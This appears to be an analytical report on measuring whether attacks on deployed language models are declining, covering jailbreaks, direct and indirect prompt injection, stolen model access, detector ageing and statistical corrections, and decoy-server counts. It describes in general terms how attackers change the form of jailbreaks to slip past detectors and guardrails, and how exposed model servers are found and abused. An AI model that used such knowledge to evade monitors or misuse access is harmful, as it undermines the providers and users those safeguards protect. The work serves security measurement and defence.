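# Measuring Whether Attacks on Deployed Language Models Are Becoming Less Common

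## What it means for attacks to become less common

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce a fitting continuation of any text it receives. A deployed model is one that outsiders can reach through a chatbot, a programming interface that other software calls, or another product that includes the model, such as an email assistant. Some outsiders try to make the model do things that its provider or other users would not want. Providers respond by training models to refuse certain requests, adding filters and banning accounts.

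Determining whether attacks are becoming less common takes more than simple counting. "Attacks" covers several different activities, and "less common" can refer to at least five quantities, which don't necessarily rise and fall together.

### The kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a user might get a chatbot trained never to swear to do so by asking for a scene with a foul-mouthed pirate. That case is harmless, but providers worry about users who want malware or phishing emails. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while a universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain, so people can share and reuse it.

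Direct prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking. In most products, the developer gives the model standing instructions, and in a direct injection the user types something that overrides them. For example, a user might get a furniture shop's assistant to write limericks about cats when the developer told it to discuss only furniture. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies both as "direct prompting attacks", in which the attacker is the main user of the system.

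In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page, email or document so that a model reading it will follow them. This can work because many applications give the model the developer's instructions and the outside text in one stream, with no reliable way to keep them apart. In an April 2026 survey of the public web, Google found pranks of this sort, including a page with invisible instructions for AI assistants to change their tone. As NIST points out, the person harmed by a malicious injection is often the user, who asked for a summary of a page without knowing that it contained instructions.

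Access theft is the unauthorised use of someone else's model server or account. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* compares it to tapping a neighbour's water supply to run a car wash. The security trade calls it LLMjacking, a name that Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024) used for attacks in which intruders reached cloud models with stolen credentials, aiming to resell the access. Techzine describes a later operation in which one party scanned the internet for model servers without a password, another tested whether they worked, and a marketplace resold the access at 40 to 60 percent off while the owners paid full price. None of these steps requires tricking a model, so a model that refuses every harmful request is just as easy to steal access to.

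### Five quantities

The first candidate for "less common" is the total number of attempts. Next comes the attempt rate, which is attempts per unit of exposure, where exposure means the amount of use, or the number of targets, over which attacks could occur. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve their goal. Then there are total successes, and finally the harm that the successes do. Multiplication ties them together:

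- total attempts = exposure × attempt rate
- total successes = total attempts × attack success rate
- harm = total successes × average harm per success

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart they can drift.

| Quantity (invented figures) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 100 million | 300 million | triples |
| Attempt rate (per million conversations) | 200 | 100 | halves |
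| Total attempts | 20,000 | 30,000 | up by half |
| Attack success rate | 3% | 2% | down by a third |
| Total successes | 600 | 600 | level |
| Harm, at $50 and then $80 per success | $30,000 | $48,000 | up 60% |

This provider could truthfully announce that the rate of attack had halved, even though its monitoring staff faced 50% more attempts than the year before and just as many attackers succeeded. When use triples, successes fall only if the attempt rate multiplied by the success rate drops to less than a third of its old value. In the table, it drops to exactly a third (½ × ⅔). When use of a technology is growing fast, a falling rate is therefore weak evidence that the total is falling.

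In real data too, how often attackers try a method can differ from how often it succeeds. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted dialogues from a red-teaming challenge, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, into seven families of jailbreak. Impersonation and fictional scenarios made up 51% of the dialogues, but a different family had the highest success rate, 17.2%. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest, 9.4%. With differences this large, the overall success rate would change if attackers changed their mix of methods, even if the model stayed the same.

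The success rate also depends on the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time on average when the judge was a keyword match on the reply, but 2.7% when it was another language model with detailed scoring instructions. A laboratory that switched judges between two annual reports could make the success rate appear to rise or fall sharply even if nothing else had changed.

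What counts as an attempt is also unsettled. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 replies to each unchanged request, and the success rate was 100% under keyword matching and 50% under the model judge. In these rates, a request sent 100 times counts as one attempt. A server log would record 100 attempts, nearly all of which might be failures.

Harm is what most people care about, but it is the measure least directly tied to what attackers do. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the top ten security risks for applications built on language models. For the 2026 edition, OWASP analysed actual incidents for the first time, alongside its usual vote of practitioners (Invicti, 2026). The voters put prompt injection first. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports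 that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says the count understates the risk because teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that the low count is a sign that the defences are working. Both explanations assume that attempts are common. That may well be true, but the incident count cannot show it, because there would also be few incidents if hardly anyone were trying.

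### What counts as the same attack

An attack class is a set of attacks grouped by a stated rule, which may be based on method, route of entry or goal. The choice of rule can determine whether a study will find that attacks are becoming less common, even before anyone collects data.

Standard categories of attack differ between organizations and change over time. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* explains that OWASP's 2025 list treated jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. NIST defines a jailbreak by its goal, getting round restrictions on output, and an indirect injection by who mounts it, a third party. If jailbreaks halved while hidden instructions in web pages doubled, a count using NIST's categories would show one fall and one rise, while a count using OWASP's might show no change. Akamai notes that the 2026 edition of the OWASP list kept the name "prompt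 injection" but widened the definition. Invicti lists among the additions attacks that cross from one medium to another and attacks that persist in a model's memory. Anyone who counted "prompt injection" by the 2025 definition one year and the 2026 definition the next could find an increase caused only by the change in definition.

It is harder to decide whether an instruction's intent should affect whether it counts as an attack. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) confirmed 15,387 hidden or visible instructions to AI systems on web pages and in server responses. They labelled 4,093 of these as data protection, such as notices forbidding AI systems to reuse personal information, and 3,096 as attempts to unmask AI bots, such as on a sign-up form. One instruction could carry several labels. These are indirect prompt injections by route and method,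 but many people would hesitate to call a site owner an attacker for trying to keep scrapers out. If "attack" includes such defensive uses, the total could rise because website owners had become more annoyed with AI companies.

The unit of counting can also distort the measured trend. In the same data, one template, a request for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages on only two hosts, while another, a request for endless repetition of a fixed phrase, appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts. Two site operators could quickly remove every copy of the first, and a count of pages would show a large decline.

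Any definition has to make clear whether a class of attacks has declined when one wording disappears and people pursue the same goal with another.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) split each jailbreak into an exploit, the wording that fools the model, and a payload, the harmful request it carries. They found 76 distinct exploits in 188 archived snapshots of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted universal jailbreaks and voted on them. They used the votes to simulate which exploits people would have used each day, making half the choices in proportion to each exploit's current popularity and half in proportion to how fast it was gaining votes. In 2023, one exploit after another dominated the simulated sample and then declined, but the goal was still to get around the model's safety training.

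Attacks declined repeatedly that year when counted by wording, but there is no sign of a decline when they are counted by goal. The simulation could not have shown one, because it drew ten jailbreaks for every day, so the total was fixed and only the mix could change. The data do show that wordings commonly disappear, which is expected because providers train their models on known jailbreaks and users look for new ones.

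Attackers can also easily produce many wordings of the same attack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on a comparison of two automated attack tools used against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working injections and the other found 4,282. When the researchers retrained the model on each collection separately and attacked it with methods it had not met, the model trained on the larger collection did worse. Attacks succeeded against it in up to 19 of 40 test tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The test was small and used tasks chosen for their weakness, though the pattern held in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute the gap at least partly to repetition, because a tool that finds a working trick rewords it thousands of times. One of the two tools could pass its own check for variety by changing capital letters.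 Their remedy, *PIPETTE* (2026), sorts successful attacks by technique instead. If thousands of distinct strings can amount to a few attacks, a drop of several thousand strings does not necessarily mean that attacks have become much less common.

A class of attacks defined by wording is too narrow to support a claim that attacks are becoming less common, because almost any wording eventually falls out of use. A class defined by goal alone is too broad. Some participants in the *Guarding the Guardrails* challenge got what they wanted simply by asking, and a goal-based class would group them with those who used a technique. Defining classes by technique is more useful for most purposes, provided that whoever does the counting fixes the rule in advance and also reports the total for the wider goal. Without that total, readers cannot distinguish a decline in attacks from displacement, in which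 attackers move to another model, method or route.

A detector has a built-in definition of the attacks it counts, even if nobody wrote one down. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their data and did not update it. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A count based on that detector would have fallen by about 5% even if the number of jailbreaks had stayed constant, a small example of the general gap between recorded and actual attacks.

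### Who needs the answer

A provider needs the attempt rate and the success rate for each technique to decide whether to relax a filter that annoys harmless users. It needs the total number of attempts to decide how many people to hire for its monitoring team. If it relied on the falling rate in the invented example instead, it would hire too few people.

A company thinking of buying an assistant that reads incoming email and can send payments needs to know how often an injection succeeds against that product in that configuration, and how much damage a single success could do. A worldwide fall in attempts would do little to reassure it. Coker reports that OWASP advises assuming that someone will eventually get past the model's defences and limiting what the model can do when that happens. A buyer who follows that advice depends less on attacks becoming less common.

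Regulators have reason to look at total successes and harm across all providers, because attackers who move from one company to another improve the first company's figures without improving anyone else's. Researchers who want to know whether a defence works usually need the success rate, measured with the same attacks and judge each time. Even then, NIST cautions that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment and may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could achieve.

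The natural evidence for all of them would be the providers' own conversation logs, but privacy restrictions keep outside researchers from testing on those, as Piet and colleagues found. That leaves five partial sources:

- Decoy servers, known as honeypots, pose as exposed model servers and record whoever probes or attacks them.
- Scans of web pages search large archives of the public web for instructions aimed at AI systems.
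- Providers' enforcement figures count the accounts that a company has banned, or the abuse it has reported.
- Bug bounties pay outsiders to report ways past a model's safeguards, and so generate a count of reports.
- Reruns take attacks from earlier years and try them on newer models, as *JailMeter* (2026) did with 11 jailbreak methods and 12 models.

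## How a recorded count relates to the number of attacks

Most of the available sources count what somebody recorded. An attack gets into such a count only if someone attempts it, a detector or a person notices it, and whoever noticed it passes it on. Some harmless events get in as well. One equation covers all of this:

- recorded count = exposure × attempt rate × probability of detection × probability of reporting + false alarms

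The first two factors give total attempts. For an automatic detector, the probability of detection is its sensitivity, the share of real attacks that it flags. The probability of reporting is the chance that a detected attack reaches the published figure. A detected attack may go unreported because an analyst runs out of time, a company leaves a category out of its report, or a researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody.

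Suppose that use of a chatbot doubles in a year, the attempt rate falls by 40%, and the provider installs a detector that catches 1.3 times the share of attacks that the old one did. If reporting stays the same and there are no false alarms, the recorded count is multiplied by 2 × 0.6 × 1.3 = 1.56. The provider records 56% more attacks, even though each conversation is 40% less likely to contain one.

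The recorded count can fall even when attempts increase. If use grows by 50%, the attempt rate rises by 20%, and the detection and reporting rates each fall by 30%, then total attempts rise by 80% while the recorded count falls by 12% (1.5 × 1.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.88).

To find how the attempt rate has changed, an analyst has to divide the growth in the count by the growth in the other three factors. Providers know their own exposure fairly well. Detection and reporting rates are much harder to estimate because both depend on attacks that are missing from the data. They are also averages over the attacks that occur, so they can change when attackers switch methods, even if the detector stays the same.

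A system can detect problems and still fail to report any of them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge read each test conversation and could note suspected bugs, while a separate check decided whether the conversation passed or failed. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check recorded no failures because its developers had never connected it to the judge's notes. These were software faults rather than attacks, but a provider would have the same problem if its classifier flagged abuse that never reached the public report.

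### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Epidemiologists have long dealt with medical tests that miss some infected people and come back positive for some healthy ones. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive in a few lines. Applied to attacks, it uses four quantities:

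- t, the true share of inputs that are attacks
- p, the share of inputs that the detector flags
- s, the detector's sensitivity
- f, its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags

Attacks contribute s × t to the flagged share. Harmless inputs make up the remaining 1 − t and contribute f × (1 − t). Adding the two gives

- p = s × t + f × (1 − t) = f + (s − f) × t

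and solving for t gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

- t = (p − f) / (s − f)

The subtraction in the numerator removes the flags that would appear even if nobody attacked. The division then scales up the remainder to account for attacks that the detector missed.

The table applies this to a million inputs, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are attacks. That share is assumed but plausible. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 real chatbot queries from 2023, or 0.27%, and they checked by hand only the queries that drew a harmful reply from a test model. They also measured the sensitivities used here, 99.8% for a detector when new and 94.5% nine months later. In the last column, the detector is new, but 40% of attacks have moved to a form that it catches only 30% of the time.

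| Per million inputs | New detector | Nine months later | 40% of attacks change form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Average sensitivity | 99.8% | 94.5% | 71.9% |
| Attacks flagged | 4,990 | 4,725 | 3,594 |
| False alarms (0.1% of harmless inputs) | 995 | 995 | 995 |
| Total flags | 5,985 | 5,720 | 4,589 |
| Estimated share, assuming 99.8% sensitivity | 0.50% | 0.47% | 0.36% |

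As the detector ages, the number of flags falls by 4.4% with no change in attacks. Using the correct sensitivity of 94.5% returns the estimate to exactly 0.5%. An analyst who still used 99.8% would report a 5.3% decline, which is further from the truth than the fall in raw flags. The error grows because the correction removes the false alarms, which had made the fall in flags smaller, but doesn't account for the detector's lost sensitivity.

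When attackers change the form of their attacks, the number of flags falls by 23%, and the outdated correction turns this into an estimated 28% decline in attacks, even though nobody has stopped attacking. A routine check of the detector wouldn't reveal the problem if it used the old form of attack, because the detector still catches 99.8% of attacks of that form.

The correction also adds uncertainty. If the error rates are known exactly, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p) / (n × (s − f)²), where n is the number of inputs, so halving the gap between s and f doubles the standard error. In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates from examples whose true status they know, which adds a term to the variance for each rate.

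In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. An earlier validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its false positive rate at 3.1%. Correcting for these errors gives a prevalence of 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with almost no infections. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, which the validation study estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

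The formula gives a negative share of attacks if the detector flags a smaller share of inputs than its assumed false positive rate. Unless this is due to chance, the assumed error rates are wrong for these data. A count of zero is worse because it can be mistaken for good news, and multiplying it by a correction factor still gives zero. In one batch of 100 conversations that Zhang and colleagues examined, the pass-or-fail check flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

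The biggest practical obstacle, according to Edwards and colleagues, is finding error rates that apply to the population under study. Published test scores for attack detectors often don't. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on 18 collections of attacks and harmless text and measured the chance that a detector would score a random attack above a random harmless input. For one model, this was 0.996 when the test examples came from the same collections as the training examples, but 0.912 when Fomin tested it on each collection in turn after training on the others. The detector had partly learned to recognise which collection a text came from. A provider that used the first kind of test to estimate its detector's sensitivity would overestimate the share of real attacks it catches, and so underestimate the total number of attacks.

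The formula also applies to AI judges that decide whether an attack succeeded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judges that mark a model's answers right or wrong, and an attack success rate is likewise a proportion of yes-or-no verdicts.

### Why false alarms dominate when attacks are rare

With 5,000 attacks per million inputs, about one flag in six is false. If the invented provider whose attempt rate fell from 200 to 100 per million conversations used the same new detector, the detector would flag nearly all 200 attacks and 1,000 harmless conversations in the first year, then nearly all 100 attacks and another 1,000 harmless conversations in the second. Total flags would fall by only 8%, from about 1,200 to 1,100, even though the attempt rate halved.

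*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula for the share of positive results that are real:

- share of flags that are real = s × t / (s × t + f × (1 − t))

As t shrinks, so does the first term in the denominator, while the second barely changes. For the invented provider, 83% of flags are false in the first year and 91% in the second. In Piet and colleagues' test data, by contrast, jailbreaks make up about 17% of the inputs, and only about one in 200 of the same detector's flags would be false. Most of a detector's flags can therefore be false in use even if almost none were in a test.

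Small changes in the false positive rate can then hide the trend. If the rate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the second year, the invented provider would see about 1,300 flags, 8% more than in the first year, even though the attempt rate halved. The false positive rate is also hard to measure precisely enough. With 19,650 harmless examples, the number in Piet and colleagues' data, an estimate of 0.1% has a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points, which is as large as the share of attacks in the invented provider's first year.

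Real false positive rates can be off by much more. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity. They used a curated set of instructions to set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 5% of harmless prompts. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model it was monitoring. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the rate back close to 5%. But real users change too, and a provider that launches in a new country or attracts a new kind of customer may see more flags just because the harmless conversations look different.

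Providers can have people check the flags, which removes most false alarms but makes the count depend on how many flags the reviewers can check. A team that can check 500 flags a day can't confirm more than 500 attacks a day, however many occur. The probability of reporting in the equation therefore depends on staffing.

### How detectors age

The most detailed evidence on how sensitivity changes over time comes from Piet and colleagues. Their data contain 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from their vote-based simulation of JailbreakChat. Each exploit entered the simulation on the day it gained the most votes, which the researchers estimated by interpolating between archived snapshots of the site. The other 900 came from Reddit, Discord and similar places. The researchers labelled these by hand and rejected most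 candidates, often because a prompt worked for only one purpose. They added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one. The harmless queries came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

One study compared a detector frozen after the first month, whose miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, with one that retrained itself. Each week the current version labelled the new inputs, and the next version learned from those labels as if they were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the frozen detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period. The self-trained detector caught 99.7%, the same as a version retrained on human labels.

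This is a surprisingly good result for a detector trained on its own labels. It worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough that each version of the detector could catch most of the next week's. It also needed enough human labels at the start. With one week of human labels instead of a month, and retraining every two months, the self-trained detector did no better than one that was never retrained.

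Self-training didn't help much with completely new kinds of attack. The researchers tested two automated methods that were absent from their data, AutoDAN and GCG, which use algorithms to search for text that gets past a model's safeguards. The self-trained detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew harmful replies and 14% of the GCG prompts that did, so the 30% in the table above is optimistic by comparison.

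For new attacks, Piet and colleagues proposed a different method, active monitoring. It starts with inputs that led to a harmful reply. A language model separates the suspected exploit from the request it carries, and the system then tries the exploit with ten other harmful requests on a small test model. If the replies cover at least five categories of harm, the system labels the input a jailbreak. The method needs no training data, and its performance stayed constant across the ten months. It caught 51% of the AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG prompts that had led to harmful replies.

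Active monitoring would still be a poor way to count attempts. Its 1% false positive rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless inputs. Because it checks only inputs that got a harmful reply, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks, compared with 81.5% of all attempts. If a provider made its model harder to jailbreak, this count would fall even if people kept trying just as often.

There are several reasons not to apply the 5.5% figure to current models. The data are from 2023, and most of the jailbreaks come from a simulated stream. The jailbreaks are all single messages written by people and reusable for many harmful requests, so the data exclude attacks spread over a long conversation. Most importantly, the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. An attacker who tests prompts against a detector until one gets through could make its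 sensitivity fall much faster.

More recent work supports the same conclusion, though none of it repeats the nine-month measurement on current traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs, at the Chinese security company Sangfor. Staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours updating the guardrail for each new threat and could handle three or four threats a month. Since April 2026 an automated system has produced most updates in 16 to 24 hours, and it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in its first two months. The company evidently found that a guardrail left unchanged for weeks was too far out of date.

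Faster updates improve security but make the count harder to interpret. Every update changes the guardrail's sensitivity, so monthly totals from a product like Sangfor's would reflect changes in both the attacks and the software. Even a minor update can have large effects. In one experiment by Tehabsim and colleagues, the detector MTK caught 0.2% of one family of jailbreaks aimed at Llama 3, an open model from Meta. After they replaced a quarter of MTK's harmful reference examples with ones resembling that family, it caught every jailbreak in the family, but its average detection rate for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

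Changes to a model can also break a detector that reads its internal activity. To imitate a model update, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, added a little noise to the internal representations a detector uses. The detector's ability to tell harmful from harmless inputs fell from 85% to 50%, on a scale where 50% is guessing, but its average confidence fell by only 14%. A provider watching the confidence scores might therefore miss the failure. The experiment shows that a detector can fail unnoticed, but not how often this happens, because real updates may not resemble the added noise.

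Research in older fields of security gives little support for correcting counts by lowering a detector's assumed sensitivity by a fixed amount each year. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of the web addresses that malware generates automatically, and found that they missed sharply more as the gap between training and testing grew. Yearly retraining helped only briefly. *McNdroid* (2026) trained detectors of malicious Android apps on samples from 2013. The detectors did far worse on apps from later years, but not always worst on the most recent ones. How much a detector misses seems to depend on what attackers are doing at the time, which is hard to predict from the date alone.

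Another approach is to detect when attacks stop resembling known methods. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare a stream of attack prompts with each known attack method and raise an alarm only when none of them fits. Their main version averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and raises the alarm when that average exceeds a threshold three times in a row. It detected 46% of unfamiliar methods, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Such an alarm could warn an analyst that an old sensitivity figure no longer applies. The absence of an alarm would be much weaker evidence that the figure still holds, since both versions missed more than a third of unfamiliar methods. The test also requires a stream of prompts already identified as attacks.

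### Reporting, definitions and survival

Even a perfect detector would leave three ways for a count to change without any change in attacks.

Reporting bias is error caused by a change in who reports, what they report or what is published. Criminologists call crimes that never reach official records the dark figure of crime, and its size varies a lot by offence. Police figures are fairly accurate for car theft but far too low for sexual assault. If victims become more willing to go to the police, recorded crime rises even though no more crimes take place. Similarly, a company that adds a button for reporting suspicious replies would probably receive more reports the next month.

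To estimate the dark figure, the crime missing from police records, criminologists survey samples of the public about crimes they have suffered. These surveys usually find at least twice as much crime as the police record. Attacks on language models have no obvious equivalent, because the person who knows most about a jailbreak is the one who attempted it, and someone whose assistant followed a hidden instruction in an email may never find out. A survey could ask people about their own attempts, as some crime surveys ask about respondents' own offences, but the people who do the most damage have the least reason to answer.

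Changing the case definition changes what qualifies for the count. OWASP widened its definition of prompt injection in 2026, and providers' ban figures can change in the same way when a company redraws its categories of abuse. Sometimes the definition changes inside the software. Of the six new threats that Ming and colleagues follow in detail, three were ways to disguise familiar requests and three were kinds of harm that the guardrail had never covered, such as help with gambling. Once the guardrail covered gambling, it would flag requests that had previously counted as harmless, and the total number of flags would jump.

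Survivorship bias is the error that comes from studying only cases that lasted long enough to be seen. The number of attacks visible at any moment depends on how often new ones appear and how long each one lasts. A scan of archived web pages can find a hidden instruction only if the instruction was still there when the archive copied the page. If defenders get better at removing attacks, fewer will be visible even if attackers create as many as before. The JailbreakChat data also overrepresent long-lasting exploits, because the simulation uses an exploit only if people voted for it, and one that a provider blocked within hours would have had little chance to collect votes. Two of the 76 exploits never appear in the simulation for lack of votes.

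### When errors cancel out of a trend

An undercount doesn't distort the trend if the detector misses the same share of attacks every year. If it always misses 40%, for example, a 30% fall in attacks still produces a 30% fall in the count.

The objection is right when the errors really are constant. If s and f are the same in both years, the equation for the flagged share gives

- change in flagged share = (s − f) × change in true share

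Any detector better than chance has s greater than f, so the flagged share moves in the same direction as the true share. Its percentage change is correct only if there are no false alarms. When there are many, the measured change is too small, as it was for the invented provider whose 50% fall appeared as 8%. Subtracting the false alarms would fix this. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of pandemic surveillance, does so week by week with the Rogan-Gladen correction, and notes that the correction is unbiased in large samples if the test's characteristics stay constant.

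For attacks on language models, a detector's error rates are unlikely to stay constant, and they tend to change along with the number of attacks. Attackers have most reason to switch methods when a detector starts catching them. The detector's average sensitivity then falls just as the old attacks disappear from the record, so a successful defence makes the decline look larger than it is. When a wave of attacks leads a provider to build a better detector, the new one finds attacks that the old one would have missed, which makes the rise look larger than it is.

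Claims about trends based on chat logs also depend on this assumption. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that assistants' replies became less toxic over time while users' attempts remained stable, and concludes that assistants are getting safer. That may well be true, but if the method used to identify attempts missed more of them over time, a stable measured level would mean that attempts were rising.

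Applying the correction with one set of error rates for both periods can make the comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with two language models answering biology questions, one of which was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. An AI judge's raw verdicts put the better model 12.7 points behind. After a Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models, it was 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that clearly excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other, so no single set of rates could fit both. Error rates could differ in the same way between two years of attack data.

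Fiedler also tried measuring the error rates separately for each model. This removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval now ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The equivalent for attack counts is to label a fresh sample by hand in every period. When attacks are rare, that sample has to be very large, or the interval may reflect the real uncertainty but be too wide to distinguish a decline from an increase.

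Large declines are easier to defend than small ones, because a bigger change in the errors would be needed to produce them. The kind of gradual detector ageing that Piet and colleagues measured could account for a recorded fall of about 5%, but nowhere near 60%. A change in attackers' methods could cause a 60% fall. If the detector caught only 10% of some new kind of attack, as theirs did with AutoDAN, the count of caught attacks would fall by that much once two-thirds of attackers had switched to it.

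## What decoy servers record

Anyone can put a decoy server on the internet without asking an AI company for its logs, and several security companies published attack counts from decoys in 2026. A decoy has no legitimate users, but often some of its visitors aren't attackers, or at least it is hard to establish that they all are. The attackers that decoys do attract are looking for a model to use at someone else's expense, and decoys record almost nothing about people who jailbreak commercial chatbots.

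### What a decoy imitates and logs

Most of these decoys imitate software that people use to run or share models themselves. Ollama runs open models on the owner's machine and requires no password by default. LiteLLM forwards requests to commercial models, so an exposed copy can hold keys to its owner's paid accounts with several providers. Both programs use well-known ports (numbered channels for network connections), and both have a standard request that returns a list of available models. Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, points out that an intruder can find out which models such a server offers without an exploit.

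Visitors find decoys the same way they find real servers, through search engines such as Shodan and Censys, which scan the internet and list machines by the software they appear to run. Pillar Security (2026) found that attempts on exposed servers began within hours of a listing.

The decoy then logs each request, typically with the time, the sender's network address, any key the sender tried and the text of the prompt. Companies count this activity in different ways. Zenity counts requests, which are single messages to the server. Pillar counts sessions, and so does *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, a January 2026 post by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning. A session can apparently hold several messages, because the five most common prompts in one GreyNoise campaign occurred 88,570 times in 80,469 sessions. GreyNoise calls all of these "attack sessions", although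 8,073 of the prompts were empty.

### The main deployments

GreyNoise's decoy Ollama servers recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two network addresses generated 80,469 of them, or 88%, in the eleven days starting on 28 December. These sessions probed for badly configured servers that would pass requests on to paid models, and they tried every major model family. The decoys recorded fewer than 11,000 sessions in the remaining three months or so.

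Pillar reports about 35,000 sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026, and an average of 972 a day. These figures are inconsistent, since 35,000 sessions over 40 days would average 875 a day, and an average of 972 implies a window of 36 days. The decoys may have been offline for four days, or someone may have calculated the average before the period ended. The discrepancy is small, but it could throw off a comparison with a later year by about 10% even if attackers' behavior hadn't changed. The mix of visitors was also changing quickly, and by late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools.

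Zenity's decoys imitated Ollama, LiteLLM and two other programs between 22 February and 3 June 2026. They received about 60,000 requests that checked whether a server was working or which version it ran, about 31,000 that read the list of models, and 446 that asked a model to identify itself. One address sent the same greeting 2,619 times to each of eight models. Another sent about 23,000 greetings while trying 40 different keys. The two addresses sent about 44,000 greetings in total, nearly three-quarters of the status and version checks if Zenity counted all the greetings as such checks.

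In August 2026, the cloud security company Wiz published *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a report on attacks against decoy servers. Some attackers exploited flaws in LiteLLM to install cryptocurrency miners, and others extracted its master key from memory. The report describes these methods in detail but gives no totals, so it can't be used to tell whether the number of attackers is growing.

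HoneyLabs, a smaller operator, comes closest to publishing a trend. Its *What scanners are actually trying against AI infrastructure* (2026) gives the number of distinct IP addresses that contacted Ollama's default port in each of 14 weeks.

| Operator | Period | What it counts | Count | Largest known contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | Sessions | 91,403 | Two addresses, 88% |
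| Pillar | December 2025 to January 2026 | Sessions | About 35,000 | One campaign, 60% of traffic by late January |
| Zenity Labs | 22 February to 3 June 2026 | Requests | About 91,000 in the two largest categories | Two addresses, about 44,000 |
| HoneyLabs | Late February to late May 2026 | Distinct addresses per week | 27 to 85 after the first week | Not given |
| Wiz | 90 days, published August 2026 | No total given | Not given | Not given |

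GreyNoise counted 91,403 sessions, and Zenity counted roughly 91,000 requests. The similar totals are a coincidence and don't show a flat trend, because they measure different things over different lengths of time, on decoys imitating different software. Comparing rates would also require the number of decoys behind each figure.

Adding the counts together would be no better, because it would make one busy operator look like two sources of attack. One of GreyNoise's two main addresses, with 30,514 sessions, belongs to the operation that Pillar describes, which used it to test servers for the marketplace.

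Different units can give different trends, even in the same weeks. GreyNoise's *At The Edge Clear* (2026), a weekly brief, reported in mid-April that Ollama scanning had grown 13-fold in three weeks. HoneyLabs recorded 69, 57, 54 and 69 distinct addresses in the four weeks from 22 March, so its count did not grow. Both could be right if a steady number of visitors sent far more traffic, or if the extra visitors never reached HoneyLabs' decoys.

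### Whether fewer sessions mean fewer attacks

A long record from a single operator would avoid the mismatched units. Suppose the operator's decoys log 50,000 sessions one year and 25,000 the next. To conclude that attacks halved, the operator has to assume that the decoys stayed the same, that scanners could still find them as easily, that attackers didn't learn to avoid them, and that no single visitor caused the drop.

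Keeping decoys the same is harder than keeping them running. What a server imitates strongly affects who visits. The SANS ISC, a network of security professionals that publishes a daily threat diary, describes a server that ran no AI software and received roughly 200 AI-related requests in two weeks. By contrast, Pillar's decoys logged several hundred sessions a day. Operators will therefore probably record more visits if they update their decoys to imitate currently popular software, and fewer if they let them go out of date.

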